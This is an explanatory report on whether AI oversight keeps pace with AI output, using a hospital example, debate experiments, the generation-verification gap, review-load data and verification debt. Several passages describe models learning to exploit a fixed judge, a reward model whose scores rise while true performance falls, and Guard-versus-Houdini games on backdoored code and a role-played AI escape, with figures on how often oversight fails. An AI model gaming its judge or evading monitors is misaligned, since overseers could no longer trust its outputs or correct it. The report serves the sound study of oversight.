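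The best evidence comes from answers whose quality someone knows. The developer can mix in questions that already have trusted answers and track how often the judge rejects wrong answers to them. For questions without an answer key, the haematologist could review random samples from different stages of training without knowing which stage produced each one. Suppose she finds 3 serious errors in 50 summaries from an early version and 12 in 50 from a later one. If the judge gave the later version higher scores, it has been rewarding the wrong things, and the developer should return to the earlier version.

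The haematologist's corrections can also improve the judge. In Reddy and Karmakar's training experiment with computer programs, a fixed reward model's scores rose while true performance fell by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with true results for 10% of the programs, true performance was six times as high as with the fixed one. However, running a program gives a true result in seconds, while the haematologist may need an afternoon to check one summary.

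### How far the maths results carry over

Maths problems let researchers see exactly when a judge fails, but they also make the judge's task unusually well defined. Each of Kenton's problems has one correct final answer, and if a critic points to a faulty step, the judge has some chance of confirming the error. The treatment summary has no single correct answer, and two haematologists may disagree about how much weight its trials deserve. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in such fields.

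Medicine might be easier to judge in one respect. Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. If the critic exposed a flawed step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was correct anyway. A medical judge that could reject a summary for misquoting a trial would only have to read the trial. But rewarding accurate quotations would not teach the model to choose the right trials.

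Models learn to exploit a fixed judge, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to other fields. It appeared in maths, programming, fiction and everyday instructions, with several kinds of judge. The evidence that debate prevents this exploitation is much narrower. It comes mainly from one set of maths problems and depends on a word limit that nobody has tested in medicine.

Training on a judge's verdicts can also affect a hospital that never trains a model. If the developer trained its model on verdicts from a judge similar to the hospital's, the model may already have learned to write errors that this kind of judge misses. The hospital should therefore test its judge on wrong answers from the model it uses.

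## Measuring whether judging keeps pace with answering

Suppose the hospital switches to a newer model that writes better treatment summaries, and three times as many of them. The remaining errors may be so subtle that the judge accepts them, or sound verdicts may take so long that departments act without them. The hospital should measure the accuracy and speed of oversight separately, because adding reviewers won't help if nobody can see the errors, and a more accurate judge helps little if nobody has time to act on its objections.

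### The generation-verification gap

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a system judges answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define it for simple facts, such as the capital of France. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p* and then judges its own answers. The share of its verdicts that are right is *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)TNR, and subtracting *p* gives

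gap = (1 − *p*) × TNR − *p* × FNR.

The gap is positive exactly when the manager outperforms deference. In her test, the gap was 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.75 × 0.16, or minus two percentage points.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − *p*. If a model is right 95% of the time, even a perfect judge can add only five percentage points, so a shrinking gap doesn't prove that judging has got worse. The hospital also needs to track the two error rates. It needs realistic wrong answers too, because a judge can rule out "Banana" as France's capital far more easily than "London", as Davidson and colleagues point out.

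### Models often recognise facts they can't recall

To see how the gap arises, Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. During later training on unrelated material, they also kept the ability to confirm facts longer than the ability to state them.

The strongest commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 could state the final score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, GPT 5.4, asked about both scores, would accept only the correct one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

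Judging was less reliable when a fact had changed. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer, the models stopped giving the old one but still accepted both as correct. A model judging medical answers might likewise accept a dose from an outdated guideline. The researchers did not test guidelines, or whether showing the model the current document would solve the problem.

Cheaper judges were also worse at rejecting wrong statements, the ability that matters most to a hospital. Developers often make a small model by *distillation*, which trains it to imitate a larger one. The distilled models kept more of the ability to accept correct statements than to reject wrong ones. Letting models reason for longer did not close the gap.

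*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that a model with good answers also has good judgment. A person who can write an expert analysis can usually also explain it and spot its mistakes. But West and colleagues' experiments with language and images supported the hypothesis that models can produce impressive work without a comparable understanding of it, though the results varied by task.

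These findings are compatible because Davidson found that models recognised single facts better than they recalled them, while West compared models' understanding with that expected of people who produce such work. The 2023 models are also old. But a treatment summary contains more than single facts, and someone who can recognise every figure in it may be unable to weigh the trials. A gap measured on basketball scores is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge the summary's recommendation.

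### Oversight success as the capability gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight changes when the supervised model is more capable than its overseer. Language models played four games in which one side, the *Guard*, tried to oversee and the other, the *Houdini*, tried to defeat the oversight.

The researchers rated each model as a Guard and as a Houdini using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Houdini's rating is *d* points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

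1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

At equal ratings the chance is 50%, and at a 400-point disadvantage it is about 9%. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, which they measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once it plays perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

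| Game | Guard's task | Skill as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Guards improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about level | 9.4% |

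The 51.7% for debate is much higher than the other figures but only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by flipping a coin. All the percentages are success rates calculated from the fitted lines, not observed ones. They assume *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still.

An invented case shows how nesting works. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both skills rise one point for each point of general ability. The model that needs oversight is 800 points above the first Guard. Direct oversight would succeed 9% of the time. With one intermediate model, the Guard has an even chance at each of the two steps, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps raise the figure to 33%, but beyond four, the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If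 the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, adding steps would only lower the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified. They told the models to be deceptive, but a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. They tested single steps, then assumed that the steps of a longer chain succeed or fail independently. Most of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and stronger models mainly wrote more working backdoors rather than less detectable ones. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from actually escaping.

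The games have no equivalent of the hospital's haematologist, the published trials or the limited time for review. They also pit the overseer against an adversary, while most errors in a treatment summary are probably unintentional. The percentages therefore don't transfer to medicine, but the hospital could still use the method by running the same oversight procedure on answers from successively stronger models and plotting how often it catches the wrong ones.

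### When output triples and reviewers don't

Software companies already have records of what happens when AI speeds up production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. It roughly reached the goal in April 2026.

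| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled. The number that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, while the number without any human comments roughly quadrupled.

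He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a bug fix soon afterwards. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or faults may take longer to be found when fewer people look at the code. He and colleagues note that their measures would miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and engineers chose when to adopt the tools, so results may differ at other companies.

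Approval speed is a poor measure of whether review keeps up, because a quick approval may mean that the change was easy or that nobody reviewed it. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes written by AI agents went through faster on average than human ones, possibly because they were smaller. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

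A company-wide average can also hide who is skipping review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in a sample of repositories from AI developers, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it.

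### Research that takes experts days to grade

Judging research takes much longer than reviewing a small code change. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to write their own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who knew the questions as well as anyone, then graded the results. The agents could not have found the original papers' answers online.

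The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised weak experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and unclear writing. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues say the quality was unambiguously poor. A second model made similar mistakes on one of the questions, though newer models may do better.

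This kind of grading is trustworthy, but it took experts days, so the researchers could study only two papers. Ordinary peer review is easier to obtain but less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which a leading AI conference gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

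It is not clear that AI reviewers are the solution. They raised many of the same objections as the human authors, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, and how often this one would reject a good paper is unknown.

The agents also made poor use of the criticism. The AI reviews mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Even correct criticism doesn't improve an answer if the recipient can't tell which objections matter.

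### Why more answers may not mean more confirmed answers

Suppose a research institute can pay for 60 expert reviews a month, and 2% of its model's answers are correct. Its filter rejects 58% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, close to OSVerify's results on research-level proofs. By the review-load formula, experts read about 23 answers for each correct one, so they confirm fewer than three a month. The table shows what happens if one thing changes:

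| Change | Correct answers confirmed per month |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Ten times as many answers of the same quality | 2.6 |
| Twice as many expert reviews | 5.3 |
| Twice the share of correct answers (4%) | 5.2 |
| Filter rejects 90% of wrong answers | 9.7 |

With the original filter, about 140 answers fill the experts' month. If the model writes 1,000, about 430 pass the filter and 370 of those wait for review. Zong and Zhang (2026) call such a backlog of unresolved claims *verification debt* in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*.

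The institute can still benefit from extra answers if it makes the filter stricter. A 5% limit on false rejections makes sense when each correct answer is valuable, but much less sense when most correct answers will never reach an expert. If a stricter setting rejected 95% of wrong answers and half of the correct ones, about 59 of 1,000 answers would pass, and 10 of those would be correct. A real filter may not reach those rates, because the wrong answers that pass the strictest threshold may be the most convincing ones.

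### The case for optimism

Better models can also be better critics. In Engels's Mafia, Debate and Wargames experiments, the overseer's skill rose with general ability. Nie and colleagues found that a model could judge a single alleged error more reliably than a whole proof, and Davidson's models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. If a hospital upgrades its judge whenever it upgrades its summary-writing model, the gap between their abilities won't necessarily grow.

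An optimist can also argue that oversight is a matter of degree. The haematologist could judge almost any single summary if she spent a month on it, but the hospital has thousands of summaries and can spare only minutes for most of them. A method is useful if it gives better verdicts for the same expert time, even if some errors still get through. On this view, a judge only has to keep the harm from missed errors acceptably low for the questions the hospital actually asks, not work for every conceivable answer.

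### The case for pessimism

Ma argues that better AI won't be enough, because careless or dishonest people can always use less reliable systems. When publication brings rewards and a plausible paper is cheap to produce, people will submit plausible but wrong papers, however good the best models are. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that one system wrote whole papers for about $15 each and another wrote 100 in 228 hours.

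Ma adds that checking must be done separately for each paper and is harder to run in parallel than writing. This argument is convincing for human experts but less so for AI judges, which a developer can copy as easily as the models that write the papers. The accuracy of the copies' verdicts is a more serious concern, because a thousand copies of one judge will tend to miss the same errors, and judges can lose accuracy when developers train a model on their verdicts. Model judges and experts have also disagreed about which version of a synthesis of many documents was better.

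Missed errors are especially harmful when later work builds on them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes systems that save intermediate results for reuse. If the verifier is weak, false lemmas accumulate among the saved results and ruin the run. Errors could accumulate in the same way in a hospital that lets a model write new summaries from its old ones.

The optimists' evidence is strongest for errors that someone can point to, such as a misquoted dose or a false step in a proof. The pessimists have the better case when the answer depends on weighing evidence, because nobody has shown that model judges are improving at this as fast as models are improving at writing persuasive syntheses. For a particular hospital, the question is whether its judge still catches the new model's mistakes with the expert time the hospital has, which it can test.

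### Making producers pay for more of the checking

When writing a plausible paper took months, the effort discouraged some unreliable work. Ma argues that institutions should restore the balance by having authors do more to make claims checkable, for example by publishing blueprints that link claims to evidence. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each careful reader one hour, it saves time overall once more than ten have used it.

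A producer could have AI write the blueprint too, and then the blueprint would do little to discourage careless work. It might still save readers time, but only if the links between claims and evidence are real. The hospital should therefore check a few links at random and return the whole summary if any of them is false, so that the producer rather than the haematologist has to find the other errors.

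Some institutions have made submission harder. Ma reports that in October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles in computer science to have passed peer review, after AI made such articles quick to write. This reduces the workload of arXiv's moderators but shifts the work to journals and conferences. It may also keep out sound articles by people without easy access to either.

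Zong and Zhang would also preserve checks that researchers already make but that now get lost. A reader who tests one lemma or runs a paper's code would record exactly what she checked and in which version. Their scale of checks ranges from noting that a paper is relevant to successfully using its results in later work, so that a hundred brief endorsements wouldn't count as one thorough audit. Scarce experts would then first check claims that are uncertain, important and neglected. Zong and Zhang have not yet tested the scheme, and they recognise that people could flood it with worthless papers.

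Organisations can also reduce the number of things people must judge. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that each change should take less work to oversee as changes become more frequent, with software making the mechanical checks and people deciding only the rarer policy questions. For example, the haematologist could approve the dose rules that hundreds of summaries must follow.

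### What an organisation should track

To check accuracy, the hospital should measure both error rates whenever it changes its model or judge. It should use fresh questions and the new model's own wrong answers, since last year's mistakes may be much easier to catch. It should report results on the hardest questions separately and have the haematologist review a random sample of accepted answers.

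To measure speed, an organization should count how many answers need a verdict, how many receive one, and how long departments wait. It should also record how many reviews end in approval and how many include a written reason. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which work may skip human review. Tracking the expert hours spent per confirmed correct answer would show whether the filters save time.

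No single figure is enough. Suppose the hospital adopts its new model between January and June, while the haematologist can still review 100 answers a month:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Answers that are correct | 90% | 95% |
| Judge's wrong-answer rejection rate | 60% | 45% |
| Judge's false-rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| Generation-verification gap | +1.5 points | −2.5 points |
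| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 40 | about 83 |
| Answers the judge rejects | 105 | 210 |

The judge now misses more than half of the errors, and twice as many wrong answers reach the departments. An administrator who looked only at the share of accepted answers that are wrong would conclude that oversight had improved. The haematologist could review nearly all the rejected answers in January but fewer than half in June. The hospital should improve the judge or find the haematologist some help before it lets the departments ask more questions.
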